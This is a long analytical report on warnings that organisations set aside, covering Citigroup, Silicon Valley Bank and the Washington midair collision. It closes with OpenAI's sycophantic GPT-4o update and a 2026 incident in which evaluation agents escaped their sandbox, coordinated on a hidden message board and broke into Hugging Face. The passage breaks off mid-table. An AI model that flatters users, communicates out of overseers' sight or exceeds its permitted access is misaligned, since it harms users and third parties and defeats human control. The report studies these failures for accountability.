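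- When auditors asked why Citigroup had bought one rejected loan, the written answer did not mention that it was one of 260.
- An internal investigation of another pool reported its approval rate of 72% but did not say that the minimum was 90%.

A Commission lawyer had Bowen cut about a third of his testimony before the hearing, according to *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (New Economic Perspectives, 2015), a blog post critical of the Commission. In *Was This Whistle-Blower Muzzled?*, Angelides (2013) denied that the Commission had caved in to pressure and said it had referred Bowen's allegations to the Justice Department.

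### The e-mail to Robert Rubin

Bowen says he warned managers in his division from June 2006 onward. On November 3, 2007, the day before Prince resigned, he e-mailed Citigroup's chief risk officer, chief financial officer and chief auditor, as well as Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who chaired the executive committee of the board. American Banker's *Citigroup Executive Warned of Subprime Risks* quotes his warning of "breakdowns of internal controls" and "significant but possibly unrecognized financial losses". He asked for an investigation by people outside his division.

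A company lawyer phoned three days later to say that Citigroup took the e-mail seriously. Bowen wrote to the lawyer twice more that year and, by his account, heard nothing until January 7, 2008. He then spent more than five hours explaining the problems in a series of calls. On February 6 Citigroup gave his remaining underwriting duties to other managers, and the following week it put him on paid leave. He came to suspect that the executives had not wanted details before they certified the company's controls at the end of the year, but he gave no direct evidence for this.

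Rubin testified that the e-mail "was acted on promptly" (Puzzanghera, *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout*). When the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission asked him for a timeline, he replied that the e-mail had gone to "the appropriate personnel" and that Citigroup should be able to describe what they did (correspondence collected by the Commission, 2010).

Citigroup's lawyers replied on November 1, 2010, that the company had investigated as soon as Bowen first raised the matter in 2006. They wrote that it had dismissed the head of the group responsible for reviewing loans before purchase, set up a working group that included Bowen, and added staff and technology. Before he sent the e-mail, they said, the company had closed the channel that bought pools of loans, and afterward it had reviewed the issues again.

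Some of this fits Bowen's own testimony, which mentions a working group and new automated reports. If the letter is accurate, the e-mail mostly described problems that Citigroup already knew about and had started to fix. The Commission had asked who responded and when, but the letter named nobody and gave no dates for anything done after November 3. It also did not say whether the share of defective loans had fallen.

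A faster response that November could not have prevented Citigroup's largest losses. Those losses, eventually $30 billion, came from about $43 billion of supposedly very safe top layers of CDOs and related commitments, which had little to do with Bowen's prime loans. Acting on the 2006 warnings could have prevented some smaller losses, including the cost of buying back prime loans.

### What readers earned by not acting

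The best evidence that incentives mattered is that the same clients, reading the same Clayton reports, responded differently to two kinds of problems. Clayton checked whether each loan met the lending rules and whether it complied with consumer protection laws. Johnson said, and Beal agreed, that when Clayton found a legal problem, most clients did not buy the loan, because they could be liable for it. When a loan broke the lending rules, they negotiated.

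By contrast, a bank could lose business by rejecting loans. Johnson thought banks often waived failures so that a lender wouldn't sell its next pool to a competitor. Checking more loans would have made this problem worse, because the bank would have found more failures to reject or keep quiet about. Laboratory experiments have found that people avoid information when ignorance makes it easier to act in their own interest.

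At New Century, once the country's second-largest subprime lender, quality assurance staff reported severe errors. A senior executive then recommended removing their results from the company's statistics on loan performance, and the company later dissolved the quality assurance department. The company's internal auditors rated the lending department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews, and the head of lending cut their budget.

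Pay encouraged the same behavior. The Commission found that pay systems "too often rewarded the quick deal, the short-term gain" (reprinted for a court case by the National Credit Union Administration, 2015). The people deciding whether to buy a pool could earn their bonuses years before its borrowers defaulted.

Greed is probably not the whole explanation, because banks acting only on greed would have sold everything they knew to be bad. Citigroup kept $43 billion of mortgage-related risk, which suggests that many people there believed the securities were safe.

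### A shared forecast

Susan Mills, who ran a mortgage group at Citigroup, told the Commission that the losses came from "an unprecedented and unanticipated collapse in the housing market". She had an interest in saying so, but disinterested economists have made a similar argument. On this view, the main mistake was a forecast of house prices that nearly everyone shared, and better ways of passing on loan reviews would have changed little.

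While house prices rose, borrowers who could not keep up their payments could usually sell or refinance. Loans based on false incomes therefore did investors little visible harm, and each year without losses made faulty loans look safer, much as each safe landing had made foam strikes look safer at NASA.

The people responsible for monitoring prices were not very worried. In 2005 the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee heard five presentations on housing, one of which concluded that the mortgage system "might bend but will likely not break". Fed economists wrote in an internal memo that even a large fall in house prices would not lead to widespread defaults. Citigroup ran three kinds of stress test on its CDO holdings. Two of them replayed market movements since the late 1990s. Because such securities had never lost money in that period, those two tests would have shown no losses until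 September 2007.

This argument is at least half right. Clayton's 28% figure contained no information about when house prices would fall, and even a perfect reporting channel would have delivered it to people who still expected prices to rise.

It underrates the link between loan quality and prices, though. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, told Congress that growth in riskier mortgages was helping to push prices in some places to unsustainable levels. Prices also rose strongly in Canada but then fell only modestly and temporarily, which researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland attributed partly to tighter lending standards. Not everyone shared the forecast, either. In 2005 Richard Brown, chief economist of the agency that insures US bank deposits, warned of a "credit-induced boom" that could end in a "systemic bust", but he was writing for regulators rather than the banks that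 received Clayton's results.

Better routing of the loan reviews probably could not have prevented the crisis, but it could have let investors refuse the worst loan pools or pay less for them. Those loans would then have been harder to sell and so less attractive to make.

### The Basel principles and Silicon Valley Bank

On October 15, 2007, Citigroup told the public that it had $13 billion of subprime exposure. A presentation to a board committee dated the same day listed $55 billion, including the CDO holdings and related commitments. Prince later said the company had thought of these as fundamentally different because experts considered them so safe. He also did not believe that Citigroup had done its own analysis of the mortgage securities inside its CDOs before 2007. Like other banks, it relied on ratings. Findings like Bowen's therefore had no obvious route to the people holding the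 largest risk, or from them to the board. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that Rubin told the Commission, "You really are depending on the people who are there to tell you."

The Commission voted to refer Rubin to the Justice Department over the figure Citigroup had given the public, according to Fortune (2016), but the government never brought a case against him. Citigroup paid $7 billion in 2014 to settle civil claims over its mortgage securities. A Reuters report reproduced on Bowen's website says prosecutors then decided they lacked the evidence to charge individuals.

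In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*. The principles require a bank to be able to quickly and accurately add up its exposure to a given risk across the whole company, even in a crisis. Reports must also reach the people who need them in a form they can use. The world's largest banks had until January 2016 to comply.

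In November 2023 the committee reported that only two of the 31 banks it had assessed complied fully, and that no single principle was fully in place at all 31. US regulators fined Citigroup $400 million in 2020 over weaknesses that included its management of data, and about $136 million more in 2024 for making too little progress.

Full compliance would have helped with the discrepancy between Citigroup's $13 billion and $55 billion figures. It would have helped Clayton's clients less, because they already had usable figures and good commercial reasons to ignore them.

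The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, on March 10, 2023, was closer to Clayton's case. The bank was too small to be subject to the Basel deadline. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that the bank had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank responded by changing its model's assumptions about deposits, which reduced the measured risk without changing its bond holdings. Its executives' bonuses depended on short-term earnings and shareholder returns, with no measure of risk.

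The Fed's supervisors had recorded many of the bank's problems. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof before reaching a conclusion, so they kept collecting evidence while the bank grew weaker. On March 9 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, and regulators closed it that morning.

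## The 2025 Washington midair collision: close calls in a database nobody analysed

The Federal Reserve's supervisors had at least written up Silicon Valley Bank's problems as findings, but much of the evidence about Reagan National Airport, across the Potomac River from Washington, was raw radar data. Nobody counted the close calls in it until after the midair collision had killed 67 people.

At 8:48 p.m. on January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the river about half a mile from the airport, killing everyone on both aircraft. The jet, American Airlines Flight 5342 from Wichita, Kansas, had 64 people on board. The helicopter's crew of three were using night vision goggles on a flight to evaluate one of the pilots.

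### The route and the runway

The helicopter was following Route 4 on an FAA helicopter chart of the area. It ran along the river's east bank, opposite the airport, with a ceiling of 200 feet. Airplanes landing on runway 33 crossed that bank on their way down. Six weeks after the crash, the NTSB calculated in an urgent report, *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), that a helicopter over the bank at 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal glidepath. The gap shrank if the helicopter flew out over the water, and the chart set no limit on how far from the bank it could fly.

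Only about 4% of arrivals used runway 33. For those arrivals, controllers usually relied on "visual separation", in which a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it. Without visual separation, the two aircraft had to stay 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

That night one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was responsible for 12 aircraft. He had asked Flight 5342 to switch to runway 33 to make more room between landings. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the jet in sight. When the controller told the crew to pass behind it, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

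### What the records held, and who held them

The count came from the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS), in which the FAA, airlines and others pool safety data. Its analysts reviewed 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings at Reagan National between October 2021 and December 2024. They found 15,214 events in which an airplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of these, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. All 85 involved an arriving airplane.

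ASIAS was one of several places where evidence had accumulated. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes the main ones.

| Record | Who could use it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA, software that scores encounters between aircraft from radar tracks | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS | Picking out single encounters for staff to review |
| PDARS, radar tracks joined into complete flight paths | FAA air traffic staff | Studying how efficiently traffic flows |
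| Collision alerts stored on airliners | The airline concerned, ASIAS | Monitoring safety across an airline's flights |
| Pilots' voluntary reports to their airlines | The airline concerned, ASIAS | Finding hazards that pilots have noticed |

The FAA did not routinely add up the encounters in either radar system. ARIA sent staff 874 reports about the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers looked at each report separately, mostly to check whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near midair collision. The FAA also had no standard definition of "too close", so two people searching the same data could have got quite different counts.

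ASIAS did look for patterns, but its comparisons of airports did not separate helicopters from other traffic. It had identified some risk near two bridges farther from the runways. Closer in, it could detect very little, because airliners' collision-avoidance systems stop issuing their most urgent alerts below about 900 feet on descent, and about half the airliners using the airport did not store the milder ones.

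In 2022 the FAA introduced a "barrier analysis review", a process for studying encounters in bulk and telling airports where the risk lay. It withdrew the process for revision after three months and had not brought it back nationwide by January 2026. FAA rules also required regional directors to review every helicopter chart annually, but the agency could not produce any record of such a review for the Washington chart.

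The FAA had people to examine single encounters and people to watch national trends. Only the chart review should have led someone to ask how often helicopters on Route 4 came close to airplanes, and there is no sign that anyone was doing that review.

### What the controllers proposed

Some people at the airport had seen the danger without using a database. On May 24, 2013, an airliner heading for runway 33 broke off its landing and narrowly missed a helicopter. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the controller had told the helicopter to pass behind the jet and then accidentally turned it the wrong way.

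Tower controllers formed a working group that year and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway. Members told investigators they raised the idea again later. One remembered hearing that the route had to stay because of "continuity of government operations or security". The NTSB could not find the proposals or any replies, so this account depends on what members recalled after the crash.

A later attempt is better documented. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. The FAA's charting office confirmed that it had received the request in 2023. It adopted the boundary changes in the same proposal, which dealt with helicopter noise, but left out the hotspots because the term applied to traffic on the ground and the chart's specification did not include them. This reason concerned the chart's format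 and did not address whether a collision was likely.

The controllers had chosen the hotspots by going through ARIA reports, so they had analyzed part of the data. But they worked in the tower and had no power to move the route.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) also mentions helicopter operators who had raised concerns about known conflict areas. A contractor who audited the tower told its manager about possible conflicts with the helicopter routes. A former quality-control specialist said she had repeatedly reported the misuse of visual separation and suffered retaliation for it. She contacted investigators only after retiring.

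The controllers' warnings went unheeded for a different reason than the radar data. Counting the encounters would have strengthened the controllers' case, but they also needed a decision maker who was obliged to respond.

### The NTSB's findings on the FAA and the Army

The NTSB published its final report, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, on February 17, 2026. Its statement of probable cause begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. It then lists the agency's failure to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations, and the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation. The board also blamed the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower's workload, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters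 could be.

Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, gave Congress the full analysis in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (DCA is the airport's code). It says the FAA's air traffic organization had "multiple opportunities to identify the risk" and that its management had eroded the safety culture. The evidence on culture is mixed, since some employees feared retaliation but controllers at the tower said they felt comfortable reporting concerns.

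The Army knew even less than the FAA. It did not take part in ASIAS and had no program for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Defense Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to pay for it. The Army therefore did not know how often helicopters flew too high. In the 13 months to the end of January 2025, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 went above the ceiling at some point.

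The Army did not hear about the problem from its pilots either. In the year before the crash, pilots in the brigade filed no hazard reports of any kind. Until shortly before the crash, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety. Three pilots told investigators they had assumed that staying under the ceiling kept them clear of airplanes, which was understandable because nothing on the chart indicated otherwise.

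### Did the close calls look normal?

At a hearing on August 1, 2025, Homendy asked why nobody had found the pattern before the accident. Nick Fuller, a senior FAA air traffic official, replied that the airlines, the Army and the FAA had all missed the risk. He said that "most of the operations that we looked into were actually compliant", according to CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows*. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chair, told CBS that the close calls had looked like "noise in the data".

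Fuller was probably right about compliance, but compliance was a poor test of safety. Visual separation has no minimum distance, so a helicopter could pass a couple of hundred feet from an airliner without anyone breaking a spacing rule. All 15,214 events were closer than the standard that applies without visual separation. If the FAA had measured them against that standard, it would have seen how heavily the airport depended on pilots spotting each other in time.

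Radar cannot show whether the pilots had seen each other, and many of these encounters may have been safe, but there was reason to check. In November 2024 an audit team heard controllers tell arriving airliners that nearby helicopters had them in sight before the helicopter pilots had said so. An Army instructor later admitted that he sometimes reported distant traffic in sight before he had found it. The NTSB called this "normalization of deviance", the term Vaughan had used for NASA.

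The number of events was also an obstacle. Under the wider definition there were about 13 a day, far too many to investigate, but under the narrower one there were about two a month, which a single analyst could have investigated. Controllers had a similar problem with the tower's collision alarm, which went off often. An earlier study of such alarms had estimated that 81% to 87% were nuisances. The alarm sounded before the collision, and the controller responded about six seconds later by asking the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight.

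The FAA's choice of comparison also mattered, because Reagan National looked better than average when compared with other airports. Airliners near it received 13.9 of the most urgent cockpit alerts per 10,000 flights in the five years to February 2025, against a national average of 21.7, which ranked it 114th of 257 airports. But the figure covers conflicts with every kind of aircraft and leaves out the last few hundred feet of descent, where Route 4 passed under the approach.

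A fairer comparison would have counted only encounters between airplanes and helicopters, at the few airports with charted helicopter routes. It would also have divided the encounters near runway 33 by the landings on that runway, because its small share of traffic could make the risk look low. An even simpler check, which needed no radar data, was to look for helicopter charts that recommended altitudes below 1,000 feet. Of the nine charts the FAA published, only those for Washington and Los Angeles did. Anyone who then compared Route 4 with the glidepath to runway 33 could have found the 75-foot gap.

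The lack of collisions among the 85 closest events was not very reassuring. Taken alone, that record is compatible with a collision risk of up to about 3.5% per event (the upper 95% confidence limit). At 26 events a year, a 3.5% risk would mean nearly one collision a year. The route's longer history was better evidence of safety, since the chart dated from 1986, but traffic had grown since then.

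### Las Vegas, and what remains undone

In March 2025 the FAA removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. According to the FAA's *Timeline of actions for DCA Midair Anniversary*, a rule published in January 2026 permanently bars nonessential helicopter flights from certain areas nearby.

The FAA also started searching its data on other airports. Chris Rocheleau, then its acting head, told senators in March 2025 that the agency received "tens of millions of pieces" of safety data, FlightGlobal reports. He said it was using machine learning and language modeling to scan incident reports and other sources for areas of concern, starting with ten places where helicopters and airliners shared crowded airspace.

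According to the FAA's *Rotorcraft Safety Roundtable Media Readout*, the analysis found several immediate problems at Las Vegas. Collision alerts there fell by 30% after the agency made changes, according to *Plane collision alerts drop 30% at Las Vegas airport* (Funk and Golden, 2025). CBS News reports that the drop occurred over three weeks, which is too short to show that the improvement lasted. Near Los Angeles, the FAA lowered the traffic pattern around Van Nuys Airport by 200 feet after a trial appeared to reduce alerts on airliners landing at neighboring Burbank.

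Software like this helps with the volume of data, but people still have to decide what counts as too close and who must act on the results. The NTSB asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of these encounters, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft had been involved in one. Telling operators can make a difference. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off airliners' alerts near Reagan National.

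The FAA's first national study of helicopter routes, in April 2025, left out Reagan National. The agency later said it had analyzed the airport separately, but had not given the NTSB that analysis by the time the board completed its report.

*A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter* (Skores, 2026) reported in August 2026 that aircraft were still getting too close to each other. The next month, the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations inadequate, including one about equipment that would show pilots the aircraft around them, according to the AVweb article *NTSB* (Ryan, 2026). *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a further review in November called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle.

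## Two warnings at OpenAI that were read and set aside

Nobody had counted the close calls in the radar data at Reagan National, but staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice noticed a problem in 2025 and raised it. Both times, the company decided against doing what they wanted. In April it released an update that some of its testers found odd. In June it chose not to tell police about a user whose conversations had alarmed some employees. Eight months later, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

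OpenAI's own statements are the main source of information about both decisions. Press reports and lawsuits whose claims have not been tested in court add some detail about the shooting, but much of what happened inside the company is still in dispute.

### The April 2025 update

Between May 2024 and the start of May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a model that ChatGPT ran on. The update it finished rolling out on April 25 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, describes a model that also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Such behavior is unpleasant for most users and could be dangerous for someone who is unwell.

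The cause probably lay in the last stage of training. The model writes answers, the developer's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI's early assessment was that this score and several other changes had each looked good separately but together weakened the main score that had kept sycophancy in check.

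Before the launch, OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, run on fixed sets of test questions | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers, who spend hours talking to the model | Whether it behaves as OpenAI intends | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
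| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Included no measure of sycophancy |
| Trials with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI had not yet turned any of that work into a launch test. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with attempts to use the model to hurt others, whereas a sycophantic model mostly endangers the person talking to it.

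The company had good numbers and a few uneasy testers, and it trusted the numbers over the testers. It later called this "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers. Staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

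### What an impression is worth

The decision to launch was more defensible than it looks now. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A company that stopped a release over every vague misgiving would release very little. OpenAI did not say how many testers had doubts, whether any of them wrote down an example, or how often testers had felt the same way about updates that turned out fine.

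But the numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI judged the trial partly by the same kind of thumbs-up ratings that had helped train the update. A model that has learned to please people will get good ratings whether or not its answers are good for them.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose one update in ten has a serious fault of this kind, and trials with users go well nine times out of ten whether the fault is there or not. After a good trial, the chance of a fault is still 10%. Suppose also that testers get a bad feeling about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. If they report a bad feeling, the chance of a fault rises to 25%. Their complaints would be wrong three times out of four but still more informative than the trial.

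A one-in-four chance of a fault would justify a few more days of work, even if it might not justify abandoning an update. OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update on subjective grounds alone. It could also have asked the testers for the exchanges that had bothered them, run similar prompts through the old and new models, and compared the answers. Without some follow-up of this kind, the testers were in much the same position as Columbia's engineers, who could not justify their request for photographs without the evidence the photographs would have provided.

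In OpenAI's defense, it could reverse its decision. A company can reasonably accept more risk with an update it can withdraw in a day, provided somebody notices the fault quickly. Users noticed this one over a weekend because the flattery was so obvious, but a subtler change might have lasted for months.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to consider blocking a launch over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user trials looked good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

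The promise to listen to testers may matter more than the new test, which covers only sycophancy. The next fault that nobody has thought to measure may also appear first as somebody's impression. The promise is also harder for outsiders to check, because they see the updates a company releases but not the objections its testers raised beforehand.

### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenarios of gun violence, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human review. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned the account but did not call the police. A spokeswoman later said the case had not met the company's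 threshold for contacting police, which is a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

OpenAI's vice president of global policy gave the same explanation to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, in a letter dated February 26, 2026. O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Based on what they could see, the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

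The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and younger brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, before killing herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs suing it disagree about who made the June decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints that students, teachers and others filed on September 2. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that Chris Lehane's public relations and policy team overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been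 involved and denied that public relations had played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him.

Both sides could be partly right. A dozen people may have disagreed, and "the team recommended a referral" and "the case did not meet the threshold" would then both be simplified accounts of the same argument. A recorded reply from June 2025 would settle most of the dispute.

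### The case for a high threshold

O'Leary points out in the letter that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. Most of those who mention violence are not planning any. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that they may be asking about the news, writing fiction, or expressing fear or anger. A mistaken report could send armed officers to the home of someone who wrote a grim short story. It could also discourage people with violent thoughts from confiding in someone who might have talked them out of acting.

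Reporting more cases also uses up police time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company flags 50,000 accounts in a year and that 40 of the users are planning an attack. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer 20 of them to the police, along with 50 harmless users. Under a looser rule, they refer 35, along with 2,500 harmless users. The looser rule identifies 15 more attackers, but only about one report in 72 is correct, compared with two in seven under the strict rule. Whether the looser rule is better depends largely on what the police do with a report, because a phone call to a parent harms an innocent person much less than a raid does.

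This argument is weaker for this account than for the mass of flagged accounts. An automated filter had already flagged it, and about a dozen people had reviewed it, some of whom wanted to call the police. Few accounts can receive that much attention, so referring every case that divides reviewers this way would presumably add far fewer reports than loosening the rule for all accounts.

The word "imminent" caused a separate problem. The attack came eight months after the ban, so anyone who judged in June that violence was not imminent was, in a narrow sense, correct. Imminence is a sensible test when police must decide whether to act immediately, but it works badly for someone who may attack months later. Under OpenAI's rule, serious cases without a date went unreported to the police, just like harmless ones. The ban also ended the conversations on the only account OpenAI knew of, so the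 company had little chance of noticing if the danger grew.

Police might also have been able to combine evidence that no single company held. The Decoder mentions that the attacker had allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. OpenAI's reviewers had no obvious way to know that, just as the FBI lawyers who advised on Moussaoui did not know about the Phoenix memo.

None of this shows that a report would have prevented the shooting. The British Columbia government argues in its lawsuit that a single phone call could have done so, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). But the police would have had to take the call seriously, find the user and have legal grounds to do something useful. The reviewers had presumably also read many other disturbing conversations that were not followed by violence. A fair judgment of their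 decision would compare this user's account with the others they saw that month.

### A new threshold and the old cases

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had begun working with mental health, behavioral and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company would consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

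The policy OpenAI published in April 2026 still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the evidence reviewers could accept for such a risk changed.

O'Leary wrote the letter 16 days after the shooting, so work on the new criteria seems to have started before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by February 10, OpenAI could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the old ones, and by its own assessment it would have reported this one. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI did not answer. Boeing made a comparable mistake when it gave MCAS more power without repeating the safety analysis.

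Solomon later asked for this kind of second look. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Solomon said OpenAI would do it. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

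In an April letter to the local newspaper, Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). Eby had already called for a national threshold for when AI companies must go to the police. Owen and Hayes (2026), two researchers at McGill University, urged ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* to bring chatbots under a planned law on online harms.

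Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". A legal threshold would take the choice of rule away from the company, but it would still involve a trade-off between missing attackers and reporting innocent people, and it could push companies to report too much. Before Tumbler Ridge, a company that didn't report a user usually heard nothing more about it, but now it can expect lawsuits if that decision was wrong. People reported by mistake are scattered and may never learn why an officer called, so excessive reporting could go unnoticed for years. Published figures on how many reports companies make, and how many lead police to a real danger, would help. O’Leary promised "transparency" about OpenAI's reports to police but gave no details.

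### The courts, up to December 2026

Seven families sued OpenAI in April 2026, and the 30 complaints followed in September. The British Columbia government sued for negligence later that month. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they should be heard in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the government had sued in California because OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

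The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating. In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order to hand over certain documents, according to the Canadian Press report *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

On December 3 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep all the chat logs sealed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Corley ordered their release on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI had been negligent.

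The logs may help outsiders judge the June decision, but only the conversations the reviewers had at the time are relevant. OpenAI says it did not know about the second account until after the attack, so anything the user wrote there is evidence about the company's detection system, not the reviewers' judgment.

### An impression and a threshold

OpenAI set aside the testers' unease about GPT-4o partly because the testers had no numbers to weigh against the good results. Measuring more and writing clearer rules may not be enough to keep warnings from being set aside. The employees who were worried about the account in Tumbler Ridge had a clear rule, and it worked against them. Once the company had decided that the conversations fell short of "credible and imminent", it apparently gave little weight to the fact that several people who had read them were still worried.

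In both cases the company had a good answer to a narrower question than its staff had raised. Users did like the April update, but the testers were worried about how it behaved. The June conversations may well have shown no imminent attack, but some reviewers thought the user might eventually hurt people.

Both of OpenAI's remedies give human judgment more weight. It promised to let testers' opinions block a launch, and it made the referral criteria more flexible. That is probably right, but two reviewers may treat similar users differently, and a recorded reply matters more when there is no fixed rule to check a decision against.

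The two decisions also differed in how soon OpenAI could learn from them. Its users exposed the mistake with GPT-4o in about three days. After the ban in June, the company heard nothing for eight months, just as it would have if the user had been harmless. Reviewers who decide not to call the police rarely find out whether they were right, so they cannot rely on experience to learn that a threshold is too high.

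## The 2026 Hugging Face incident: early signs in OpenAI's own test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents (carrying out long computer tasks by themselves). Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that the intruders were probably its own models. OpenAI learned this about three weeks after a decision not to stop the test, whereas it had heard nothing for eight months after banning the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account a year earlier.

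Staff had noticed related behavior since late May. Most of what is known about this comes from a technical report and a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both of which OpenAI published on August 26. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behavior and published their findings the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

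### What staff saw

The ExploitGym evaluation tests whether a model can break into software. OpenAI ran it with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the test safe. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without open internet access, but the agents all got their software from a shared server. In May, during training runs, agents began leaving notes for each other on that server, and the notes grew into what OpenAI calls a message board.

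| Date | Who saw what | What they took it to mean | Whom they told | What authority they had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. | OpenAI doesn't say. | OpenAI doesn't say. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. | OpenAI doesn't say. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reports scanning of the internal network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board. | A problem that did not require stopping the run | OpenAI doesn't say. The same leaders did not know about the board a week later. | On-call staff gave advice. OpenAI doesn't say who had the final word. |
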